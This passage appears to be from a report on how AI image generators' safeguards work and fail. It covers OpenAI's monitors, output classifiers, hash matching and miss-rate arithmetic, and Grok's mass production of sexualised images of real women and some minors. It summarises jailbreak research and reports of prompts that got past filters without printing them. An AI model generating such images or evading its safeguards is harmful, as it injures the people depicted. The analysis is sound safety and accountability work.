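ChatGPT Images 2.0 combined several of these checks. Suppose a photographer photographs an adult stranger at a bus stop, with the stranger's agreement, and asks ChatGPT to replace the grey sky with a sunset. Safety classifiers check the request first and detect nothing prohibited. The text and photo then go to the image tool, where a second model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, checks both. The monitor can process images as well as text, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the company's policies. Because the photo shows a clothed adult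 and the request changes only the sky, the monitor allows generation to begin.

Now suppose the photographer asks for a sexual version of the same photo. The classifiers should block the request before it reaches the image tool. If they don't, the monitor still can. If both fail, generation begins, although in thinking mode the model may draw something harmless instead. Either way, the finished picture then goes through another check.

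Finally, suppose somebody else copies the original photo from the stranger's social media page and asks for the same sunset. OpenAI's rules forbid this edit because the stranger has not agreed to it. But the text and photo are the same as in the photographer's first request, so the checks have no basis for treating the two requests differently.

In Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a language model for the first check instead. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a system card for Images 2.6.

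### Predicting a picture from its description

A check on the text examines only a description of the picture, but the harm lies in the picture itself. Even a detailed request leaves much of the picture for the model to fill in, including the pose, clothing and framing.

While testing DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that people could obtain prohibited pictures using harmless words, and described this as a particular weakness of classifiers that check requests. Early versions also occasionally produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, in response to innocent requests.

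A flagged prompt can also produce a harmless picture. To train a classifier for finished pictures, OpenAI first labelled each picture as safe or unsafe according to whether its prompt had been flagged. Many of the labels were unreliable for this reason, and the company had to clean the data using a tool that examined the pictures themselves.

Prompt filters have improved since then, but the problem remains. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0's instant mode, checks on the request caught 77% of the cases in which the model drew a prohibited picture, leaving the other 23% for a check on the picture itself.

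## Checking the picture: output classifiers and the combined miss rate

An output classifier can catch a prohibited picture that came from a harmless request, but only after the service has used computing power to generate it.

### From a picture to a decision

The output classifier that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 shows the basic steps. CompVis, a German research group that helped create Stable Diffusion, describes it in *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* as a tool for identifying pictures that are not safe for work. The classifier is based on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a piece of text into a vector, or list of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned pictures so that a picture and a matching description get similar vectors. The classifier stores a vector for each prohibited concept and compares every finished picture's vector with all of them.

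The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the picture's vector and b is the concept's. To get a · b, the software multiplies each number in a by the matching number in b and adds the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

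CLIP's vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the picture's vector is (3, 4) and the stored vector for one concept is (4, 3). The top of the formula is 12 + 12, or 24. Both vectors have a length of 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For a second concept with the vector (5, 0), the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. Each concept has its own threshold, because harmless pictures come closer to some concepts than to others. If the thresholds were 0.9 and 0.7, the picture would exceed the first but not the second. The software would replace the picture with a black rectangle, because exceeding one threshold is enough.

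Many newer classifiers learn from labelled pictures instead of comparing each picture with a list of concepts. Hive's *CSAM Detection* documents a commercial classifier, developed with Thorn, that converts the picture into a vector, deletes the original and then scores the vector. The scores for "CSAM" and "not CSAM" are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Stable Diffusion's checker is separate code that runs after the generator has finished, and the generator works just as well without it, so people who ran the model on their own computers could switch the checker off.

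### Models that judge the picture against a policy

A similarity score can't reflect why somebody wanted a picture. A drawing of a breast might illustrate a leaflet about cancer screening, for example. OpenAI's current image generators therefore use the monitor described in the previous section for the final check, because it can reason about the request as well as the picture.

OpenAI also changed how it evaluates its safeguards. It used to ask whether a picture matched a category of prohibited content, and now puts more weight on whether the outcome would be harmful. The drawing in the leaflet, for example, might match a category for nudity without harming anyone.

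New models often launch with stricter policies and more computing power to enforce them, according to Help Net Security, and OpenAI adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model. An error rate measured at launch may therefore be out of date a few months later, even if the image model has not changed.

### Matching known abuse images

Unlike a classifier, hash matching looks for copies of particular pictures. An exact hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, but a perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses the picture.

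To compute a simple perceptual hash, software could shrink the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, then write 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each of the others. The result is a string of 64 digits. A compressed copy of the picture might differ from the original in two or three digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half. The software counts the differences and reports a match if there are few enough. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ use more elaborate calculations for the same purpose.

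A service also needs a list of hashes to compare with. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for businesses that use its models, notes that some suppliers offer only the software or only the list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has lists of known CSAM, and one of AI-generated CSAM. A company can also add to its own list. OpenAI matches uploads against both Thorn's library and images that its own child safety team has flagged, which makes it easier to stop an image that a reviewer has already identified.

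ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that newly created material won't match any existing hash. Hash matching is therefore more useful for pictures that people upload than for those that an image generator creates. Runway, which makes AI video and image tools, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it checks uploads with both hash lists and a classifier. OpenAI does the same.

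### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for finding new abuse images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the classifier gives a separate signal for whether an abuse image may be AI-generated, and that NCMEC helped train and evaluate it. OpenAI offers it free to approved organisations, which must be able to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC.

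OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing one on pictures users uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures but find about the same number of abuse images. Suppose the existing classifier flagged 1,000 pictures, of which 100 showed abuse. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so the share of flagged pictures that showed abuse would rise from 10% to about 19%. This fits OpenAI's statement that pictures flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

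OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, including results by age, race and sex. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images labelled as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The signal therefore missed 38.7% of the images labelled as showing Black people, at least about two and a half times the miss rate for any other group (9.7% to 15.5%).

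If the test set resembles real abuse images, this classifier protects Black children less well. Rodriguez and colleagues expect other companies' classifiers to have similar biases, but nobody can check because those companies have not published model cards. They note that fear of criticism or even liability discourages companies from publishing such figures. ROOST adds that the classifier is less accurate for the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

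### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier that makes few mistakes can still be wrong about most of the pictures it flags. Suppose a service checks 10 million pictures and 1,000 of them are prohibited. The classifier catches 95% of the prohibited ones, which is 950. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999,000, which is 99,990. Only 950 of the 100,940 flags are right, or about 0.9%. Most flags are wrong because permitted pictures outnumber prohibited ones by about ten thousand to one.

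The service can raise the threshold so that the classifier flags only pictures with higher scores. The table uses invented error rates to show what might happen to the same 10 million pictures.

| Threshold | Prohibited pictures caught | Prohibited pictures missed | Permitted pictures flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 50 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 850 | 150 | 9,999 | 7.8% |
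| High | 600 | 400 | 100 | 86% |

The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged picture. If the service only withholds it, a wrong flag means the user loses a picture, and a low threshold may be reasonable. If the service closes the account or reports the user to NCMEC, a wrong flag can seriously harm an innocent person. A service can therefore withhold pictures above a low threshold and send only those above a high one to a human reviewer, who decides whether to report them. OpenAI's guide recommends human review for high-confidence or especially severe signals.

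The share of correct flags also depends on the proportion of test pictures that are prohibited. Suppose a developer tests the low-threshold classifier on 5,000 prohibited pictures and 5,000 permitted ones. It catches 4,750 of the prohibited pictures and wrongly flags 50 of the permitted ones, so 99% of its flags are right. Its miss rate and false alarm rate are the same as before, and the only difference is that half the test pictures are prohibited. According to ROOST, the model card for OpenAI's CSAM classifier contains a warning about this.

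The classifier's early users reported results that are hard to compare for similar reasons. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were new CSAM, but this figure leaves out the lower-confidence flags. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but a company may have reasons to ban someone, or not to, besides whether the picture is illegal. A third company, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That implies a miss rate of 10% for this kind of content, but it doesn't show how many harmless drawings the classifier flagged.

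Small false alarm rates matter more as a service grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reports that people create 4 billion pictures a week with the company's products. A safeguard that wrongly blocked 1% of them would block 40 million harmless pictures a week.

### Who gets the false alarms

Some users get more false alarms than others. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone who works in the lingerie and sleepwear industry complained that Google's image generator had begun to reject ordinary product pictures. Even text-only requests for beachwear or nightgowns failed. Another developer was building a tool that lets shoppers see clothes on themselves. It worked for office wear and hiking clothes but often failed for sleepwear and beachwear.

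A few complaints can't establish a false alarm rate, and the users could not tell whether a prompt filter or an output classifier had stopped them. But their experience is compatible with a low overall rate. If one permitted picture in 500 showed swimwear or sleepwear, and Google blocked all of those and no other permitted pictures, its false alarm rate would be 0.2% overall but close to 100% for a company that sells swimwear.

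Classifiers' error rates can also differ between groups of people. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three widely used classifiers for sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures. The classifiers wrongly flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men, even when the pictures showed everyday activities. A service that lowers its threshold to protect women from NCII may therefore also wrongly block more pictures of women.

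### How the layers combine

Most hosted services use several safeguards, and a prohibited picture reaches the user only if all of them miss it. Suppose a service's prompt filter misses 10% of prohibited requests, its model fails to refuse 20%, and its output classifier misses 5% of prohibited pictures. Out of 10,000 prohibited requests, the prompt filter lets through 1,000. If the safeguards fail independently, the model accepts 200 of those, and the output classifier misses 10 of the resulting pictures. The combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%.

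Independence means that a request that got past the prompt filter is no more likely than any other to get past the remaining safeguards. This is often untrue. In the worst case, all 500 requests that would defeat the output classifier also defeat the other two safeguards. All 500 then produce a prohibited picture, and the combined miss rate is 5%, fifty times the rate under independence. It can't be higher, because the output classifier still catches the other 95%.

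The actual combined miss rate will usually be somewhere in between. If 2% of prohibited requests get past every safeguard, the combined miss rate is at least 2%, however well the safeguards handle the other 98%. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help.

Safeguards might fail together for several reasons. They may apply the same policy, so a gap in the policy affects all of them. Developers may have trained them on similar examples. In Images 2.5, a single monitor checks both the input and the finished picture, so if it wrongly treats something as allowed under the policy, it may make the same mistake twice. Some information, such as whether the person in a photo has consented, is missing from both the text and the picture, so more checks of the same kind won't help.

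A safeguard that uses different evidence from the others is more likely to catch what they missed. For example, an output classifier can detect nudity that the request never mentioned, and a hash list can identify an abuse image even if a classifier gives it a low score.

A developer has to test an extra safeguard on the requests that got past the others to find out how much it contributes. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the chat model's refusals cut prohibited output on outside testers' requests by just over a third, so the chat model let through roughly 64% of the requests that had defeated the other checks. Comparing this figure with the chat model's miss rate on all prohibited requests would show how strongly the failures were linked, but OpenAI did not publish that rate.

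Adding safeguards can also increase false alarms, because any one of them can block a permitted request. If each of three safeguards wrongly blocks 2% of permitted requests and their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If they all make the same mistakes, they block only 2%. So safeguards that fail independently let through fewer prohibited pictures but also block more permitted ones.

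All this assumes that any safeguard can block a picture by itself. When a fast classifier chooses which pictures a slower model reviews, as in some of OpenAI's systems, the service blocks only the pictures that both flag. If the fast one misses 10% of prohibited pictures and the slow one misses 5% of those it receives, together they catch 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The combined miss rate is 14.5%, which is higher than either model's rate, but the service has fewer false alarms.

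### OpenAI's test of Images 2.5

OpenAI tests the whole set of safeguards together, so it doesn't have to assume anything about whether they miss independently. For Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote difficult requests meant to produce prohibited pictures and ran them through the two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and through Images 2.0. An automated system then labelled the results.

| Requests and model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown |
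|---|---|---|---|
| All categories: Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All categories: Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| All categories: Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content: Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual content: Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual content: Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

For most subjects, the models usually produced a harmless picture. Only about one in ten requests for sexual content ended that way, and the safeguards had to block nearly all the rest, which they did well. Of the sexual requests to Sunburst that ended in either a block or a prohibited picture, about 0.6% ended in a prohibited picture.

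For requests about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, Sunburst's figure in the last column was only 2.86%, but the safeguards blocked just 10.2% of these requests. Of those that ended in a block or a prohibited picture, more than a fifth ended in a prohibited picture. This is only a rough estimate of the miss rate, because some of the blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures.

The test also seems to have been small. OpenAI does not give the number of requests, but the smallest number that fits all the percentages for sexual content is 193. In that case, 0.52% means one prohibited picture, 1.04% means two and 2.07% means four. With one failure in 193 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.9%. For extremism, both new models scored 0.00%, but the percentages fit a test of 39 requests. A system with a true miss rate of 7% would have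 about a 6% chance of producing no failures in 39 requests.

This is why Sunburst's apparent improvement over Images 2.0 is uncertain. OpenAI tested the models on the same requests, and none of the differences in how often users saw a prohibited picture was statistically significant. OpenAI points this out for the categories where the new models did slightly worse, but it is equally true of those where they did better.

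OpenAI warns that the automated labels may contain errors. If the labelling system shares some of the monitor's weaknesses, it will label some prohibited pictures as harmless, and the real miss rate will be higher than reported. The system card also gives no false alarm rate, although OpenAI published one for its 2025 system. A stricter monitor could have produced the same drop in prohibited pictures while also blocking many more permitted ones.

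Finally, the card's categories do not match the ones that matter most in law. The card has no separate rate for sexual edits of real people's photos or for sexual pictures of children. The "sexual" category could include either, and compromising pictures of real people also appear under "other", with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards. A reader therefore cannot tell from the card how often Images 2.5 produces NCII.

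The 1.09% miss rate also doesn't apply to everything people make with the service, since most users never ask for anything prohibited. But people create 4 billion pictures with it each week. If they made one attempt as difficult as those in the test for every 100,000 pictures, there would be 40,000 attempts a week, and about 440 would produce a prohibited picture at that miss rate.

### Google's model card

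Google publishes less about the safety of its image generators. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists the company's safeguards, including filtering of the training data, further training based on feedback, and safety filters in the finished product. It also describes four kinds of safety evaluation, including tests by specialists who look for weaknesses and by evaluators outside the development team. But the card gives no results from these evaluations, not even a miss rate or a false alarm rate, and refers readers to the card for the underlying language model, Gemini 3 Flash, for more about safety.

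The same card is much more specific about quality. It gives scores for the model's pictures and those of competitors, including OpenAI and xAI, with a margin of error for each score. A customer can learn from it which image generator draws better infographics, but not which one is less likely to produce a sexual picture of a colleague. Independent tests provide some of this missing safety information. *A Safety Report* reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% on one public benchmark, compared with 40% for the competing model Seedream 4.5.

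## How often the safeguards fail in public use

A developer's own tests can't show how many prohibited pictures reach people once a service is public. Outsiders have to collect pictures that users have made, or send requests themselves, to find out. Most of their evidence concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns, where it publicly posts the pictures that users request. Standalone chatbots normally show a picture only to the user who asked for it, so outsiders can't count those pictures in the same way.

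### Three kinds of failure

A service can produce a sexual picture of a real person for quite different reasons.

A harmful image may get through because the developer chose to allow it. Suppose a service's rules let users edit a photo of a stranger to show them in swimwear. A classifier that passes every such edit is working as intended, and its miss rate on these edits is zero by the developer's definition. Making the classifier more accurate wouldn't help the stranger unless the developer also changed the rule.

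In other cases the rules prohibit the picture and the service checks for it, but the check misses it. Miss rates measure this kind of failure, and better classifiers or more training can reduce it.

A safeguard can also be missing from one route to the image generator. For example, a chatbot's public account might refuse an edit that its app accepts. Even if the safeguard is very accurate on the public account, it doesn't protect anyone from edits made in the app.

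Someone who sees only the finished picture often can't tell which of these happened. With Grok, they sometimes can, because xAI changed its rules on known dates and applied them to some routes before others.

### Grok before the restrictions

404 Media reported in May 2025 that X users were getting Grok to undress women in photos. In August, xAI introduced "Spicy" mode, which could generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* mentions an early report that the mode produced topless pictures of Taylor Swift for a user who had not asked for them.

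In late December X began letting users edit any picture posted on the network with one click. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. In the nine days from that date, Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

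AI Forensics found that Grok complied with simple requests, so users did not have to work around its safeguards. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a news summary from January, reports that Grok typically refused to generate nude pictures but would edit uploaded photos to show people in revealing clothes. Most of the pictures in the surge were therefore probably of a kind that Grok's safeguards were not designed to block.

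It is less clear whether xAI chose this. Its written rules banned "causing harm or engaging in abusive activity", which could cover undressing a stranger, but a developer can have a rule without building a check to enforce it. Oregon and Virginia have sued SpaceX, which has been xAI's parent company since February 2026. They allege that xAI intentionally gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. xAI's rules did clearly prohibit child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so where Grok produced sexualised pictures of children, either a safeguard missed them or that route had no safeguard.

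### How many pictures

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output on X was sexualised.

For *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 pictures that Grok had generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to assess whether each picture showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. About 53% of the pictures showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 pictures by hand and found the same proportions, though a sample that small is accurate only to within about ten percentage points. About 2% of the pictures showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. Bouchaud does not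 claim that the findings apply beyond the sample.

The most widely quoted estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. The centre took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted over eleven days. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million. In the sample, 101 sexualised pictures appeared to show children, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

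Because the sample was large and random, the margin of error on the 3 million is only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less precise, because the sample contained just 101 such pictures, which is compatible with a total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Researchers checked by hand that the people in these pictures were clearly under 18, but they checked only pictures the AI tool had flagged. The real number could be higher if the tool missed some.

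Both estimates depend more on the definition of "sexualised" than on chance. The centre counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, wearing underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids, so an ordinary picture of someone in a swimsuit counted. The 23,000 figure is not an estimate of CSAM, because a picture of a child in a swimsuit may be abusive without meeting the legal definition. The researchers took steps to avoid looking at CSAM.

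Reports differ on the number of days. The centre's period was eleven days, from the start of 29 December to the end of 8 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also gives eleven days but puts the last one on 9 January. Virginia's lawsuit refers to ten days, according to *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026). The centre's average of 190 sexualised pictures a minute fits only eleven days, since ten would give about 209 and twelve about 174. The "nine days" in other reports comes from the New York Times' separate count.

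For that count, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They analysed 525,000 pictures and estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's posts were sexualised pictures of women.

| Study | Period | Pictures examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
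| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised photorealistic pictures of anyone, including in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things, but in all of them sexualised pictures made up a very large part of what Grok posted. This agreement is useful because Musk has attacked the centre's work before, suing it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January.

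None of the three studies measured consent, so none counted non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The centre did not collect the original photos or the requests, and could not tell whether Grok had edited a real person's photo or invented someone. Some people also asked for pictures of themselves. In early January the newsletter Indicator noted that adult content creators seemed to account for a sizeable part of the visible pictures.

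Indirect evidence suggests that many of the edits were made without consent. Bouchaud found that about 93% of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post. But not all of the posts asked for a picture (a quarter or more did), so this doesn't establish how many pictures showed a person who had not agreed. CIR's *Grok’d* examined 1,625 abusive requests from a single day in January. It found that 72% concerned pictures of women and that 98% of those were sexualised. Because CIR had selected abusive requests, its figures don't show how common the abuse was.

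### The paywall and the January restrictions

On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. Futurism points out that Grok could still undress people in images for those who paid. The limit also applied only to Grok's replies on X, so people who did not pay could still use X's "Edit image" button and Grok's own app and website.

A paywall can still reduce harm by reducing the number of users. AI Forensics found that users with verified accounts had requested 22% of the pictures before the paywall and nearly all afterwards. If those users had kept making pictures at the same rate and everyone else had stopped, Grok would have posted 78% fewer pictures. But the remaining pictures would have been no less sexualised on average, unless paying users requested different kinds of pictures.

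On 14 January X announced a more direct restriction, saying it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. From then on, xAI's own safeguards were supposed to stop the Grok account on X from making such edits. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X blocked newly generated pictures of this kind only where they were illegal.

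AI Forensics measured Grok's output on X again on 13 and 14 January. The share of pictures showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10%. This is the best independent evidence that safeguards on X improved, but it can't show how much each change contributed. The second measurement came after the paywall and at about the same time as X's announcement, so xAI may have introduced some measures before announcing them. Users may also have lost interest, as Indicator had predicted. The policy brief doesn't give the size of the second sample.

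Conger and colleagues reported a week later that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's app or website, where Grok produced its most explicit pictures. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and that some of it appeared to show minors. The brief doesn't explain how AI Forensics chose the conversations, so they may not be typical. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding pictures and videos of people it suspected were minors, and it reported them to French regulators.

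The app and website can also do things that Grok's X account can't. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, notes that only the website offers video generation and preset visual styles. A safeguard designed for edited photos on X would not automatically cover these features.

### What journalists found afterwards

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a Reuters test of the Grok chatbot. Nine reporters, six men and three women, uploaded photos of themselves and each other fully clothed. They asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and told it that the people in the photos had not consented, though everyone pictured was taking part in the test.

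Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 requests, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%.

A photo can't show whether the person in it has consented, but these requests included an explicit statement that the person had not, so a prompt filter or a model trained to refuse could have acted on it. The chatbot probably had no effective safeguard against this kind of edit, because a good classifier would be unlikely to miss requests this clear.

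The lower figure in the second round is weak evidence of improvement. Even if nothing had changed, a gap this large between such small samples would appear by chance about one time in ten, and the reporters may not have asked for the same things both times. xAI did not respond when Reuters asked what it had changed. Some of the unsuccessful requests also can't be counted as refusals. Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave an error message, did not answer, or produced an image of someone else.

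The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their test provides little evidence of how Grok responds to requests for pictures that the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers. Grok might have refused those requests more often.

According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), the new safeguards stopped some of the more obvious ways of making these pictures, but people could still get round them.

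In March a Dutch court ordered Grok to stop generating undressing images, and by 19 March xAI had limited image generation on its app and website to paying subscribers. In April NBC News searched X and found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos of real women that Grok had made over the previous month. Many of the women were pop stars or actors. None were naked, and none appeared to be minors. The reporters also saw Grok refuse or ignore many requests, and the number of sexualised deepfakes on X seemed to have fallen significantly since January. Reporters can show with a search like this that a safeguard still fails, but they can't measure how often, because nobody counted the unsuccessful requests.

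X replied that it strictly prohibited such pictures and listed its safeguards, including prompt filters, frequent model updates and "analysis of evasion attempts in real time". At a hearing in the Dutch case, xAI had argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. This defence fits the April evidence fairly well, since the users NBC News found had changed their tactics to get past the new restrictions, but not the surge in December and January, when plain requests were enough.

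In June, WIRED looked through hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on Grok's website and found dozens that showed real women in highly sexualised ways without their consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some showed full nudity or sexual acts, and some were photorealistic. The website hides creation dates, so WIRED couldn't tell how many were made before xAI's latest changes, though xAI was still hosting them. The company did not answer WIRED's questions, but the material disappeared from the site soon afterwards.

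Researchers told WIRED that the filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced edits that undress real people, and some users complained that moderation had become too strict. xAI had told Canada's privacy commissioner about technical changes to stop users from altering clothing in photos and about further checks for prohibited content. But the commissioner's report, also published in June, concluded that the companies had not yet shown that these safeguards worked.

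Whether to allow sexual content in general remained xAI's choice. Musk has said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in films for adults, and xAI warns users in its terms that output may include sexual situations. The classifier on Grok's website therefore has to distinguish nude pictures of invented adults, some of which xAI allows, from nude pictures of celebrities, which the safeguards should stop. This is harder than blocking all nudity, so a developer that allows some sexual content needs better safeguards against NCII than one that allows none.

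### Other developers

People also used image generators other than Grok in this way. In December 2025, before the surge on X, *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reported that users of Gemini and ChatGPT were turning photos of clothed women into bikini deepfakes and trading advice on how to do it. Most of the pictures seemed to have been made without the women's consent.

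Two of the journalists' tests compared developers. Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Even if each had received all 98 requests, the test would be too small to prove that they never fail, but a failure rate of zero is far below 82% and 67%.

WIRED's test in June had more mixed results. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked requests based on material WIRED had found. Gemini rejected one request and produced a picture of a celebrity for another. The test used so few requests that it shows only that a major rival's safeguards could fail on the same kind of content.

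Differences between developers were much smaller when researchers tried to defeat the safeguards. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) reports that attacks in ordinary language succeeded up to 74.47% of the time on an old version of Stable Diffusion and averaged 58% to 63% on Gemini, OpenAI's Sora, Grok and Alibaba's Qwen. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that in July the security company Mindgard found a single prompt that produced sexual and violent pictures on both ChatGPT and Grok, although Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it.

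Safeguards still fail in newer models. In October, security researchers reported a way to get nude pictures from recent OpenAI and Google models that worked fairly consistently, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

These results suggest that Grok stood out mainly in how it treated plain requests. A determined attacker could get prohibited pictures from several companies' generators, but in January someone with no skill and a photo of a colleague could usually get a sexualised picture from Grok, and apparently not from its main rivals. Granting plain requests probably leads to more abuse overall than being vulnerable to determined attackers, since far more people will type a simple request than will search for a way past a refusal.

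### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

In mid-January, AI Forensics found that under 10% of Grok's pictures on X showed people in minimal attire. In the same week, Reuters got sexualised pictures from 82% of its requests to the Grok chatbot. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. AI Forensics counted pictures from the public account on X, including those from harmless requests. Reuters counted requests, all of which any strict safeguard should have refused.

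Samples of public posts measure what people see, which depends on what users ask for as well as on the safeguards. The share of prohibited pictures in a sample can therefore be very different from the miss rate, which is the share of prohibited requests that a service fails to block. If a service blocks 990 of 1,000 prohibited requests and grants the only 10 permitted requests it receives, half of its 20 pictures are prohibited, although its miss rate is only 1%. Another service might block nothing, a miss rate of 100%, but if only one request in 1,000 is prohibited, just 0.1% of its pictures will be prohibited.

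Journalists' trials start with requests, so they come closer to measuring a miss rate. But reporters choose requests that make a clear point, and they send only dozens. Their results apply only to those requests, sent by that route during those few days.

Researchers who attack safeguards choose requests that are likely to get through. Their success rate shows what a determined user can achieve, but it would greatly overstate how often safeguards miss ordinary prohibited requests. The rate also depends on how many tries the researchers allow. Mustafa and colleagues got their highest rate, 74.47%, in a test that produced four pictures per prompt and counted the attack as a success if at least one was prohibited and got past the safeguards. When only a single picture counted, the rate for the same attack was 54.95%. Their test also included violence, so neither figure is a rate for NCII. Developers'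 own tests, such as OpenAI's for Images 2.5, use different requests and scoring.

Comparisons within one study are safer because the definition and method stay the same. Reuters' comparison of four chatbots and AI Forensics' two measurements of Grok on X are more informative than any ranking that combines figures from different studies. None of these studies measured false alarms, so they can't show whether a service that refused every test request also refused harmless edits.

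The evidence has also become harder to collect. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation told NBC News that its analysts could not search behind Grok's paywall, so it did not know what users were generating there. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into sexual pictures on the network. Fewer public examples since January may mean that Grok makes fewer such pictures, but some may have moved to places outsiders can't see.

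## What a developer knew and how it is proved

A developer's knowledge is a fact that someone has to prove in court. Companies rarely admit they knew that people were misusing their image generators, so judges and juries usually infer it from documents, warnings and what the company did next. They also have to decide what the company knew and when. A developer may know that its model can generate images of nude adults before it knows that users are making fake nude images of their colleagues.

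### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

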